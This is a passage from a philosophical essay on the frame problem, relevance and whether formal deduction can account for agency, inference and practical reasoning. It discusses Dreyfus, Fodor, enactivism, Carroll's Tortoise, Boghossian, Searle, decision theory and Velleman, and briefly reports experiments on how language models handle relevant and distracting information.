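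Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they have bodies and know how to use them. A practised cook reaches for a cloth without first looking up the fact that a pan handle may be hot. If she isn't consulting a store of facts, she doesn't have to search it for the relevant ones. Dreyfus argued that this kind of anticipation belongs to a body that can move and handle things, and that putting a conventional program on wheels wouldn't reproduce it. According to Wheeler, he traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that inner representations guide intelligent behaviour.

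This describes skill well but doesn't explain much about how it works. Dennett compares philosophers to people who claim to explain a magician's trick by saying that he doesn't really saw the lady in half, he only makes it look that way. Something in the cook's nervous system must make her reach for the cloth when the pan is hot and not when it is cold, and that mechanism might turn out to be a computation.

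Dreyfus's argument also led him to predict that further progress in speech recognition was unlikely, because people hear the same sound differently depending on the meaning they expect. Machines at the time could distinguish about 20 to 100 sound patterns. He was right that expectation matters, and modern systems use the surrounding words to work out what someone said. But they do so without a body, and they now transcribe the speech of people whose voices were not in their training data.

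He could answer that transcribing speech isn't the same as being in a situation. By 2007, engineers had built robots that relied much less on stored descriptions, partly under the influence of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus 2007) argues that these failed too, and that for things to be significant to a machine as they are to us, it would need something very like our bodies and needs. That may well be true, but it is a condition for sharing *our* sense of what is relevant, which a bat or an octopus doesn't meet either.

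### Fodor on the whole belief system

Jerry Fodor was similarly pessimistic, even though he defended the computational theory of mind. He worried that the theory couldn't explain how people decide what to believe.

Suppose a woman finds that her car is missing from the drive. She might suspect a thief until she remembers that her son passed his driving test last week, that the spare key wasn't on its hook this morning, and that his football team is playing away. None of these beliefs is about theft, and a list of facts relevant to missing cars would probably not include football fixtures. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that anything a person believes may turn out to be relevant to anything else. He added that how well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends on features of the person's beliefs as a whole, such as how simple they would be if she accepted the hypothesis.

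Formal rules depend only on form, and the sentence "my son has the car" has the same form in everybody's head. Accepting it connects several odd facts for this woman, but it would create a mystery for a neighbour who thinks the son is in Australia. A rule applied only to that sentence can't distinguish the two cases. Applying the rule to all of her beliefs at once, as if they were one enormous sentence, would take far too long. A complete truth table for 100 independent statements has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰.

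Fodor also used a joke to criticize the idea that a robot should assume most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so a robot that kept track of fridgeons would have to update a fact about every particle each time. We can tell the robot's designers to ignore fridgeons, but only because we already know that fridgeons don't matter.

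Fodor concluded that the computational theory works best for specialised processes that use a limited range of information, such as those that pick out words from a stream of sound. He had no other theory of the rest of thinking.

His argument seems right about ideal reasoning. To reach the conclusion best supported by all our beliefs, we may have to consult all of them. But it isn't clear that people ever do this. The woman could easily have forgotten the football match and called the police. If human judgement only roughly approximates the ideal, a process that uses limited information might produce the same sort of approximation. Scientists do sometimes connect distant subjects, but doing so can take many scientists decades.

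Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) discusses Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars's proposal for how such a process could work. They picture the mind as many specialised processes that run at the same time and compete to put something into a shared workspace, whose contents are available to them all. When "the car has gone" is in the workspace, the process that tracks the son's plans can respond to it, and no central process has to search through everything the woman knows. This avoids R2D1's list, but it requires some way of deciding which response wins. A bad one would bring the problem back, because the woman might have a dozen responses to the missing car and spend her morning on the wrong one.

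### Living things

Enactive theorists, among them Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, think an explanation of relevance should begin before the search for relevant facts, with a living being's need to keep itself going. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, use a single cell as their example. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition, and the cell maintains that fluid by controlling what passes through its membrane. This control requires working proteins and a membrane, which the metabolism has to supply. Each process depends on the others, and if they stop, the cell dies.

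For such a being, sugar is good and poison is bad without a designer or observer having to make them so. Even a bacterium does this kind of sense-making when it swims towards food and away from toxins. What matters in the surroundings also depends on the creature. A porpoise and a single-celled paramecium both live in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like thick syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through.

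This could explain how Taylor's cat comes to have purposes of its own. It also means that some features of a living being's surroundings already matter to it, so unlike R1D1, it never faces a neutral list of facts.

One difficulty for enactive theories is that most of what people find relevant has little to do with staying alive. A historian looking for a misplaced footnote isn't trying to survive, and people sometimes knowingly give up their lives for a cause. Enactive theorists can plausibly say that human concerns grew out of biological ones, but most of the explanation is still missing.

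Something can also be relevant to a creature without the creature finding it. Suppose a mouse is asleep on the wagon in Dennett's story. It has a metabolism and could lose its life, so the bomb is highly relevant to it, but it won't work out that the bomb will move with the wagon. R1 didn't work this out either, even though it was trying to save its own battery. The enactive account may explain why anything matters to a living being, but having something at stake doesn't by itself enable the being to find the danger.

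### Is finding relevance a computation?

Jaeger and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm could fully capture how organisms find what is relevant. They borrow a distinction between small worlds and large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every problem comes with a definite starting point, a goal and a set of possible moves. In a large world most problems have no such definition, the information is patchy or misleading, and there is no end to the features that might matter. Their argument depends on these steps:

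| Step | How they support it |
|---|---|
| Organisms live in a large world. | They argue for it: nobody could list every feature that might matter, and relevant features have no common property by which to pick them out. |
| An algorithm can work only within a small world. | They mostly assume it, by defining an algorithm's world as its code, its data and the system it runs on. |
| Using another algorithm to turn a large-world problem into a small-world one leads to a regress. | They argue for it: the second algorithm needs a well-defined problem of its own, and so on. |
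| Organisms do find what is relevant, so they don't do it by algorithm. | They give examples, but assume that an inherited mechanism couldn't end the regress. |

The regress is a problem for anyone who thinks a system must choose every way it frames its problems, but it stops once the system has a framing it didn't choose. Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's responses as evolved habits, the result of trial and error over many generations, with few alternatives and little flexibility. A short program could reproduce the basic habit by comparing the concentration of food now with the concentration a moment ago, keeping going if it has risen, and otherwise turning in a random direction. If natural selection can end the regress for a bacterium, it is hard to see why a programmer or a training process couldn't end it for a machine.

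They also think heuristics, the rough rules that usually work well enough, presuppose what they are meant to explain, because a creature has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can use the right rule. A program with several ways of framing problems, and rules for switching between them, has one larger frame. But this may be true of people too. Nobody has shown that we can step outside every frame we have inherited or learned, and the many things we overlook suggest that we often can't.

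They also compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system able to express enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. They suggest that if even mathematics can't be completely formalised, it is unsurprising that the world can't be either. That may be so, but the comparison is an analogy, not a proof. An organism also doesn't need a complete theory of relevance. It needs to notice enough of what matters to survive, and many organisms die because they don't.

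Robert Rosen claimed that no computer could capture his model of self-maintaining systems. In a footnote, Jaeger and colleagues accept that other researchers have since simulated it, but they say the important question is whether we can completely formalise living systems, not whether we can compute them. A simulation can mimic a cell, but the parts of a real cell physically build one another.

The difference between simulating a process and carrying it out matters for staying alive, since a simulated cell doesn't feed anyone or die. Finding what is relevant seems more like addition, where a simulation still produces a real sum. If a simulated creature controls a robot and picks out the bomb, it has really picked it out, however different its internal workings are from ours. Whether the bomb matters to the creature is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether an algorithm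 could find the bomb.

### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an algorithm either acts on behalf of a person or organisation or doesn't act at all. On his view, genuine goals come from self-manufacture. An organism's basic goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal, whereas engineers gave a language model the task of completing text. Very broad training only makes it harder to see that the task came from them.

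His description of present computers is well supported. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines, whereas a cell's genes carry instructions for making the proteins that read them. We can store a program, erase it and load it again without affecting its performance, and it doesn't have to do any work to stay in existence, so it has nothing obvious to lose.

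The claim that only self-manufacture can make a goal one's own is closer to an assumption than a conclusion. Jaeger takes it from a biological definition of agency, similar to the "minimal agency" of Barandiaran and colleagues. The definition doesn't explain why a system must have a metabolism for its beliefs and desires to be reasons for acting.

Jaeger also lists seven features of general intelligence and argues that nobody can properly formalise four of them: common sense, setting goals, dealing with ambiguity and creating new ways to represent knowledge. He says that a purely formal system contains no double meanings. Yet language models now explain puns and respond to unclear requests with clarifying questions. He can call this mimicry, since he allows that algorithms may imitate such abilities, but then he can't also use poor performance as evidence that algorithms lack them.

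Jaeger doesn't rule out that engineers could build a machine that maintains itself. He notes that programs have long been able to imitate self-producing processes, but thinks a real case would need much more adaptable materials and new kinds of computer with no strict division between hardware and software. He expects that if anyone ever creates a general artificial intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. His argument is therefore against agents that run on digital computers, not against all artificial agents.

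A robot that found its own power and replaced its own worn parts would be an intermediate case. It would have something to lose, though its owners could keep a copy of its program. It isn't clear how much the copy would reduce what the robot has to lose, since a person with a perfect copy would presumably still want to eat. Even if the robot were fully an agent, it wouldn't show that deriving the consequences of beliefs and desires is enough for agency, because on the enactive view the robot would be an agent because it maintains itself, not because it makes deductions.

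### Networks that select without deducing

Language models find relevant facts by a method that none of Dennett's robots used. When a model processes a fragment of text, it compares that fragment with the earlier ones and gives each a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and each fragment influences the result in proportion to its weight. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model repeats this many times with different scores. The settings that produce the scores come from training, so nobody writes rules about what is relevant to what.

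The model processes everything in the text, but it doesn't derive the consequences of everything and then label them as relevant or irrelevant, so it can't get stuck as R2D1 did. The calculation also has some of the features that Dreyfus thought a computer couldn't have. A fragment with a weight of 1% is nearly ignored but not excluded. And the model represents a word like "bank" differently in a story about rivers than in one about loans, so its representation of a part depends to some extent on the whole.

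In a 2025 experiment, Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in passages of different lengths and asked language models questions that shared almost no words with it. For instance, the sentence might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to use its knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, answered 99.3% of the questions correctly when the passages were short, but only 69.7% when they were 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had scored on short passages.

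Models can also give weight to irrelevant information. In the same year, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems. The remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance that a model would answer incorrectly. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the figures are a poor guide to what the newest ones can do. The experiments still show that a system can be very good at finding a distant connection in one setting and miss it in another, or make mistakes because of a remark that most people would ignore.

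These failures are more like R1's than R1D1's. The models answer promptly, without getting stuck on irrelevant details as R1D1 did, but they sometimes overlook something that matters, as R1 did when it failed to see that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb with it. People make this kind of mistake too, so it is hard to argue that an occasional failure shows a complete inability to judge relevance. It seems that language models have overcome the form of the frame problem that paralysed the deductive robots, but don't yet reliably find what is relevant, especially when there is a lot to look through.

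Jaeger would object that the text is a small world, and that somebody else decided what to put in it. This was true of both experiments. It is less true of a language agent that can search for documents and decide which to open, though someone else still sets its task. Fodor's defenders could add that these models don't show how *formal inference* finds its premises. They would be right, because a model that weighs fragments of text isn't inferring one sentence from another. An engineer could give R1D1 a language model to suggest which facts it should reason about, and the robot might then get the battery out safely, but the language model wouldn't have used deduction to pick out the bomb as relevant.

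## Whether deduction can settle what to do

Even if a robot has the relevant facts and they mean something to it, it still has to get from those facts to an action. A deductive agent does this by deriving a conclusion and then acting on it. Philosophers have found problems with both steps, and some of these problems affect people as much as machines.

### The Tortoise's regress

In Lewis Carroll's 1895 comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles writes down two premises from a proof by Euclid, A and B, and their conclusion, Z. The Tortoise accepts both premises and challenges Achilles to make it accept Z. Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write that down as C, and accepts it too. But it points out that it could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z unless it also accepted that those three together lead to Z. Achilles adds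 this as D, and then adds E for the same reason.

```
A  Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
B  Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
C  If A and B are true, Z is true.
D  If A, B and C are true, Z is true.
E  If A, B, C and D are true, Z is true.
...
Z  Those two sides are equal to each other.
```

When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles has written about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise tells him there are several million to come. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that Carroll received no reply to the piece in his lifetime, although logicians had responded immediately to a puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers now treat the dialogue as a classic.

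The usual lesson is that a rule of inference isn't another premise. Someone who accepts A and B still has to infer Z, and adding premises can't replace that step. McCarthy's program avoids the regress because the instruction to write down "q" when it has "p" and "p → q" is part of the code that carries out proofs, not one of the sentences it stores as premises. If a programmer moved that instruction from the code to the list of premises, the program, like the Tortoise, would have every premise it needed but no conclusion.

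A practical syllogism can stall in the same way. A woman wants a drink and believes that picking up the glass in front of her will get her one, but she sits there. We might think she lacks a belief about taking means to her ends, so we add one.

```
A  I want a drink.
B  Picking up this glass will get me a drink.
C  If I want something, I should do what will get it for me.
D  If A, B and C are true, I should pick up this glass.
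...
Z  (She picks up the glass.)
```

A person can accept every step of an argument for picking up a glass and still not pick it up. In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts an argument's premises but not its conclusion. Her position is worse than the Tortoise's, because he only has to accept a proposition, while she has to move. Even if she concludes that she should pick up the glass, she has only gained another belief and still hasn't moved her hand.

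Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that people don't need anything like C to act. If a woman wants a beer, believes there is a six-pack in the fridge and heads for the kitchen, that belief and desire fully explain why she went. A smart dog can also act for reasons without any idea of what a reason is. Wright accepts that agents are subject to a norm: unless there is an overriding reason not to, "do that which you believe will satisfy your desires". But he denies that they follow it as they follow ordinary rules, which someone can try to follow and keep getting wrong. Nobody could have a normal set of beliefs and desires, be free to act on them, and consistently fail to do what they give her reason to do, because we would then have no grounds for saying that she had those beliefs and desires.

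Line 15 of McCarthy's proof, which turns a workable plan into an instruction to begin it, is a version of C. McCarthy included it as a premise, as the Tortoise would have asked. If we delete the line, the program still contains `want(at(I, airport))`, but the machine never sets off. On Wright's view, the machine then has no desire, rather than a desire it fails to act on. A defender of the sufficiency claim therefore has to say that the formula counts as a desire partly because the whole machine acts on it. She can't treat it as a desire in its own right that deduction then uses.

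### What makes a step an inference

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, asks what it takes for a person to infer one thing from another. It isn't enough for one belief to cause the other. In an example he takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee and stain his shirt, so he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief caused the second, but he didn't infer the second from the first. Nor is it enough for one thought to cause another directly. Whenever a habitually depressed man thinks that he is having fun, he immediately thinks how much suffering there is in the world, but he hasn't inferred the second thought from the first.

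Boghossian thinks the depressed man isn't inferring, because he doesn't take his first thought to support his second. He proposes a "taking condition", which requires someone who infers to take her premises to support her conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because she does. This helps explain why a mathematician is upset to hear that her conclusion doesn't strictly follow, while a scientist may not mind, since they took their premises to give different kinds of support. It also explains why almost nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but people can't see that without the proof.

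McCarthy's program seems to fail the condition, because nothing in it represents one line as supporting another. Philip Pettit argued in 2007, on similar grounds, that a robot can't reason if it has beliefs about the world but none about how propositions bear on each other, because it can't check whether two propositions are consistent and let the result guide what it believes. A programmer could try to remove this limitation, since programs can store formulas about other formulas and, at least in simple cases, check whether a set of them is consistent.

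It is hard to explain how anyone meets the taking condition. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, a small child may be unable to have it. Boghossian imagines a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that the friend must be hiding somewhere else. The boy has reasoned, but he probably has no concept of a premise. And if taking is a belief that the conclusion is true if the premises are, it is the same as Carroll's C and leads to the same regress.

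Boghossian had hoped to say that a thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion by following a rule. Following a rule, however, seems to require inference. Suppose a woman has a rule of answering emails as soon as they arrive. To follow it, she has to notice that an email has arrived and conclude that she must answer it now. We then get another regress:

1. To infer something, she must follow a rule of inference.
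2. To follow that rule, she must work out what it requires in this case.
3. Working this out is an inference.
4. So she must follow another rule, and the same thing happens again.

Making these steps unconscious doesn't help if they have the same structure, since a brain can't complete infinitely many of them either.

### Rules as dispositions

Boghossian rejects the solution that a person follows a rule by being disposed to do what it requires. Having a disposition doesn't require consulting a rule. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and a machine can be disposed to write "q" whenever it has "p" and "p → q". He says our dispositions are finite, whereas a rule covers infinitely many cases. He also thinks that following a rule should explain why we are disposed to reason as we do, and a disposition can't explain itself. Above all, he worries that this view would leave no difference between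 inferring something and merely being caused to think it.

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, replies that a more complicated disposition makes the difference. Someone who follows a rule is disposed to act in a certain way and for this to seem right to her, relative to the rule. If we ask her for 9 times 6, she answers 54, and it seems right. For it to seem right, she needn't have any particular feeling, but she must be ready to change her mind if she checks the answer, perhaps by subtracting 6 from 60, and it no longer seems right. If she had said 54 when asked for a random number, she would have had nothing to check. The depressed man likewise has no rule to check his thought about suffering against.

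A machine could apparently have a disposition of this kind. McCarthy's program doesn't, because it never rechecks its steps, but a programmer could add a routine that checks each new line by a second method and deletes the line if it fails. It is less clear whether the line would then *seem right* to the machine. Broome says that the attitude of seeming right either consists in a complex disposition or shows itself in one. A critic could take the second option and say that the machine shows the signs of the attitude but lacks the attitude itself. She would then have to say what else the attitude involves, and the regress no longer gives her a reason to think a machine can't have it.

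Wright thinks we should drop the taking condition. He argues that thinking must, at some level, include steps that suit the thinker's information but that she takes without a further state of approving them. Otherwise the regress never ends. Once we accept such steps, we have no good reason to deny that some of them are inferences. He proposes that a person infers one thing from another when she accepts the first for the reason that she accepts the second. This avoids the regress, but it depends on the idea of a person's actual reason for accepting something, which Wright admits he has no account of.

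By the time he wrote *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) had come to think that he could answer the regress and keep the taking condition. He holds that people recognise simple inferences as sound by intuition, and that a general intention can control what someone does without further reasoning. A tennis player intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right, and she doesn't have to infer anything when the ball arrives. This also helps the defender of machines, because a robot could have a state that controls its racket in the same conditional way.

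Boghossian excludes machines on different grounds. He chooses to study the kind of inference for which we hold the reasoner responsible, and he says that when a machine reasons badly, we at most blame its designers, builders or users. This choice shows little about whether machines reason, because whether we *should* hold something responsible for its reasoning presumably depends in part on whether it reasons. The taking condition itself remains in dispute. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that we don't need it to understand what inference is, while Peacocke (2026), in *Deductive Inference and Mental Agency*, endorses it for deduction.

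Broome points out that even if Boghossian is right about beliefs, the taking condition is hard to extend to reasoning about means and ends. Someone who intends to be in London and concludes that she will take the train hasn't taken "I will be in London" to be evidence for "I will take the train". If there is a valid argument from her goal to her plan, we need to know what it looks like.

### Searle on practical reason

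Searle argued in *Rationality in Action* (2001) that there is no deductive logic of practical reason. The book criticizes what he calls the Classical Model of Rationality. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the model's six assumptions include that beliefs and desires cause rational actions and that being rational is a matter of obeying rules. Searle makes the argument about logic in the eighth chapter, which also appeared in Spanish as *¿Por qué no hay ninguna lógica deductiva de la razón práctica?* (2011). If we believe the premises of a valid argument, we are committed to believing its conclusion. Searle thinks a logic of practical reason would have to work similarly, so that anyone who accepted the premises was committed to wanting or intending the conclusion.

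Searle starts with an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Someone has to be in London at 4:15 and will be there at 4:15 if he takes the 2:30 train, so he concludes that he'll take the 2:30. As a deduction this is a fallacy, like concluding that it must have rained because the streets are wet and would be wet if it had rained. Reasoning of this form doesn't commit the reasoner to its conclusion either. Searle would like his underground train to be less crowded, and he believes it would be if he killed all the other passengers, but this doesn't commit him to wanting to kill them.

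We could try to fix this by requiring the means to be necessary. But most goals can be reached in many ways, so no single means is necessary. We can get to Paris by plane, boat or kayak, for example. Even when there is only one means, it may be absurd. Searle says that, as far as he knows, the only quick way to get rid of flu symptoms is to die. Wanting to get rid of his symptoms quickly doesn't commit him to wanting to die.

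His best attempt at a valid form looks roughly like this.

```
I am to go to Paris.
If I go to Paris, I am to go the best way, all things considered.
The best way, all things considered, is by plane.
So I am to go by plane.
```

Searle still denies that a rational person with these beliefs and desires must want to fly. He also complains that it isn't at all clear what "the best way, all things considered" means. We can conclude that Socrates is mortal without a premise about what it would be best to believe.

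Searle thinks the difference arises because desires, unlike beliefs, can conflict without anyone making a mistake. He wants to be in Berkeley now and also wants to be in Paris now, but he doesn't have to want to be in both places at once. He thinks someone can even want and not want a thing because of the same feature of it, as Oedipus might find Jocasta's snoring both repulsive and endearing. Unlike a desire, a belief commits its holder to a truth, and truths can't conflict with each other.

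Another difficulty is that a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added, while new information can give someone good reason to change a decision. Suppose a woman decides to take the 2:30 train and then hears that a man to whom she owes money will be on it. She still wants to be in London at 4:15, and the train would still get her there, but she may now reasonably decide against it.

The argument works better for desires than for intentions. If the flu patient *intended* to get rid of his symptoms quickly and believed that only death would do it, he couldn't reasonably keep that intention without also intending to die. Similarly, Boghossian's example of practical inference is someone who intends to go to Paris, believes that if she goes she will buy a ticket, and so intends to buy one. Deduction can therefore help people work out what their plans require, but it doesn't settle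 which plan to adopt when they want several things and could get each in several ways.

### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

Kenny knew that his train argument was invalid by ordinary standards, and in 1966 he proposed another standard. Ordinary rules of inference never lead from a truth to a falsehood, and Kenny wanted rules that would never lead from a plan that satisfies our wants to one that doesn't. He called this a logic of satisfactoriness, and its inferences run in the opposite direction from those of ordinary logic. Given the timetable, "I take the 2:30" guarantees "I am in London at 4:15", so someone whose goal is to be in London at 4:15 may infer the plan of taking the 2:30.

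This makes the train argument valid and allows for more than one means to an end. If a taxi would also get her there in time, she may infer that plan too. Each conclusion is that a plan would be enough, so the two don't conflict as two instructions to leave by different routes would.

Some of the permitted inferences are very odd, though. Taking the train and then setting fire to the station would also get her to London, so that plan is satisfactory too. Killing the passengers is a satisfactory way to make a train less crowded. Kenny can reply that a plan is satisfactory only relative to a set of wants, and Searle presumably also wants his fellow passengers to live. A plan that satisfies a short list of wants may not satisfy a longer one, which explains how a new premise can defeat a practical conclusion.

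In Kenny's logic, a conclusion is safe only if the list of the agent's wants is complete, and nobody could write down everything they want. A complete list would also contain wants that conflict, such as being in Berkeley and being in Paris, so no plan would satisfy them all. Since a plan either satisfies the list or doesn't, the logic can't recommend a good compromise or choose between two plans that both satisfy the list.

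### Choosing by arithmetic

Decision theory handles compromises with numbers. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose the woman values being in London on time at 100 and being late at 0, and that the options have different drawbacks, which she measures on the same scale. The early train means an hour of waiting, and the taxi is expensive.

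| Option | Chance of being on time | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30 train | 98% | 15 | 98 − 15 = 83 |
| 2:30 train | 80% | 0 | 80 |
| Taxi | 95% | 60 | 95 − 60 = 35 |

The 1:30 train is best. Then the woman's sister calls to say that she can visit between one and two. Taking the 1:30 would mean missing her, which lowers that train's value to the woman by 20, to 63, so the 2:30 is now best.

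A computer can easily calculate these totals, and doing so deals with all three of Searle's difficulties. The woman's conflicting desires affect the totals in different ways without producing a contradiction. The computer can rank her several means by their totals. New information changes the ranking without showing that the earlier calculation was wrong.

We can deduce from the numbers that the 2:30 has the highest total, but not that she takes it. A program that takes the option with the highest total does so because that is how it runs. We could add the premise "do whatever has the highest total" and let the program deduce an instruction, but we would then be copying Achilles, and we would still have to connect the instruction to something that carries it out. Searle's argument therefore shows that the rules a machine uses to settle what to do must go beyond deductive logic, not that a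 machine can't settle it by following rules. The sufficiency claim survives only on the broad reading of "formal rules" that we already needed to cover BDI agents.

Human reasoning may be broader still. In *How We Think*, Junker (2025) argues that people reason with mental maps, which represent space without using sentences. On Junker's view, someone who works out what to do by using such a map is reasoning, even though they haven't applied rules to propositions.

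Searle can reply that the arithmetic assumes the values of her goals are already settled. He says that a rational person also assesses and chooses her own goals, and he asks on what basis she does so. The program needs a value for the sister's visit before it can start, but the woman may discover how much she cares about the visit only while deciding whether to stay.

Searle also believes there is a gap between a person's reasons and her action. After doing her sums, the woman can still stay at home, while the program takes the option with the highest total. Times Higher Education's *Can rationality be kicked into a gap?* reports that Searle identifies this gap with free will but admits that our sense of choosing could be an illusion, because experiencing a gap doesn't guarantee that there is one in the brain. A programmer could make the program occasionally ignore its total at random, but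 that would hardly make it freer. On Wright's view, the woman doesn't normally need to add anything to her reasons before she acts. If she regularly ignored her sums, we would begin to doubt that the numbers expressed what she wanted.

### Causing the deed in the wrong way

Whether an agent deduces or calculates, the result has to cause the action in the right way. Davidson's climber lost his grip because his own desire and belief unnerved him, and he may never have chosen to let go. In the coffee stain example, the same fault affects a belief. Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. In another example, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. This chain becomes deviant only after the man has fired. We may doubt that he killed his victim intentionally, but he certainly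 did something, whereas the climber didn't act at all.

A common proposal is that an intention must guide the movement in detail. The climber may not have intended to let go. Even if he had planned to use only his left hand, or to count to three first, his nervousness would probably have caused the same slip. When someone lets go on purpose, a different intention would have led to a different movement.

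To apply this test to McCarthy's machine, suppose it derives the instruction to walk to the car, and storing the instruction causes a power surge that happens to drive the legs towards the car. The instruction to walk to the gate would have caused the same surge and sent the legs to the same place, so the machine hasn't acted on its instruction. When the machine works normally, a different instruction sends it somewhere else. A deductive agent can therefore pass the test, and an engineer can confirm this by changing the instruction and watching where the legs go.

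But a chain can pass the test and still seem wrong. Suppose the wire to the legs is broken, and a technician reads each instruction and decides to steer the legs to match. The movements still vary with the instructions, yet they seem to be the technician's actions. Christopher Peacocke discussed a similar case in 1979, in which a neurophysiologist reads a person's intentions and produces the matching movements. We could deal with both cases by excluding chains that run through somebody else's decision. That would give us a list of exclusions rather than an account of the right way, although a working machine with no technician seems to need no more exclusions than a healthy person does.

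### Velleman's missing agent

In 1992 David Velleman argued that an agent can be missing even when the causal chain behind an action is not deviant. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend makes some offhand comments, Velleman answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had built up in the weeks before the meeting into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this made his remarks sharp. His desires caused the resolution, and the resolution caused what he said, without any nervous slip. Yet he can think that his resentment was at work and that he never made the decision himself.

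Velleman concludes that the standard theory describes a defective kind of action and leaves out the agent's own part in action at its best. He wants to explain that part without adding a self that stands outside the causal order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he looks for a mental state that plays the agent's role and that the agent can't disown. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can step back from resentment and ask whether it gives him a good reason to act. But if he asks the same question about the desire to follow reasons, he is already acting on that desire. When this desire adds its force to the motive he judges to be the best reason, Velleman says, the agent himself has taken a side.

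Alfred Mele objects that a desire can't be the agent because, unlike agents, desires don't deliberate or decide. He thinks the man in the story did take part in ending the friendship, but in a defective way. This seems a more natural description, since the man himself raised his voice, and his friend would be right to blame him. If Mele is correct, a program could act for reasons without the desire Velleman describes, though it might still need that desire in order to govern itself.

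Part of Velleman's solution is easy to program. We can give each motive a strength and represent the desire to act in accordance with reasons as a separate routine, which identifies the best-supported motive and adds to its strength. Suppose the man's resentment has a strength of 6 and his wish to make up has a strength of 4. If the routine never runs, resentment wins. If it runs, it adds 3 to the wish to make up, because his reasons favour making up. That wish then wins by 7 to 6, and he keeps his friend.

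It is less clear that such a routine would be a desire to act in accordance with *reasons*. It ranks motives by whatever standard the programmer wrote into it. Broome points out that someone can follow a rule without thinking she has any reason to, as when she avoids stepping on the lines in the pavement and tells herself off for avoiding them. A program could likewise apply its ranking rule perfectly without treating the top-ranked motive as one it has reason to act on. Broome thinks reasoning doesn't require any idea of a reason, which helps the defender of machine inference. But the desire Velleman describes is about reasons, so a program would need some grasp of what a reason is to have it.

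The program would also need to be able to disown its other motives. McCarthy's machine can't disown the desire to follow reasons, but only because it can't disown anything. The expected-utility program has a similar limitation. As long as it works properly, no motive can control its behaviour without going through the calculation, so it would never lose a friend the way Velleman's man did. But it would count resentment as one more number in the total, and it couldn't conclude that resentment should never have been included.

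## Where ends come from

Neither the expected-utility program nor a BDI agent ever revises its list of desires. People seem to revise theirs. A man who sets out to be rich may decide at forty that he would rather teach, and he may reach that decision by thinking about it.

It isn't obvious that an agent has to be able to do this. The woman at the light switch acts for a reason even if she has never asked whether to want light. Self-government does require it, but a change of ends isn't enough. A fault that overwrote `desires` at random would change what a robot pursued, but the robot wouldn't have worked anything out. We need to explain how someone can *reason* her way to a new end, and ask whether that reasoning could be deduction.

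### Deliberating about ends

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, asks how to heal a patient, not whether to. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines the modern version of this idea as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. If instrumentalism is true, a deductive agent that takes its desires as given isn't missing anything that reason could supply.

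Aurel Kolnai reversed Aristotle's saying in the title of a 1962 paper, *Deliberation is of Ends*. Bernard Williams credits him with the point that merely discovering that an action would bring about some end isn't practical reasoning. For example, a patient who finds out which pill will stop her headache has learned a fact about the pill. She starts to deliberate when she asks whether relief is worth a drowsy afternoon, which requires her to compare ends.

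Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle allowed for deliberation about ends. Aristotle's phrase for what we deliberate about is closer to "what is toward the end" than to "means", and Wiggins distinguishes two ways of being toward an end. The first is to be a means to it, as a cloak is a means of keeping warm, and someone who looks for a cloak already knows what being warm is. The second is to be part of it, as a long walk might be part of a restful holiday. To find the parts, we have to work out what would make a holiday restful, and Wiggins takes Aristotle to think that specifying an end is partly an intellectual problem.

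McCarthy's airport example doesn't raise this problem because its goal, `at(I, airport)`, is already definite, but many of the things people care about most, such as a happy marriage or a just life, are indefinite.

### Making an end definite

Henry Richardson developed this idea in a 1994 book, which Garver reviews in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*. In the process Richardson calls specification, we replace a vague end with a more definite one that still counts as a version of it.

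Suppose a woman has Friday evening free and wants the following.

```
1  I want a good evening.
2  I want to see Ruth, who has been ill.
3  I want to be in bed by eleven.
4  I want to hear the quartet play at nine.
```

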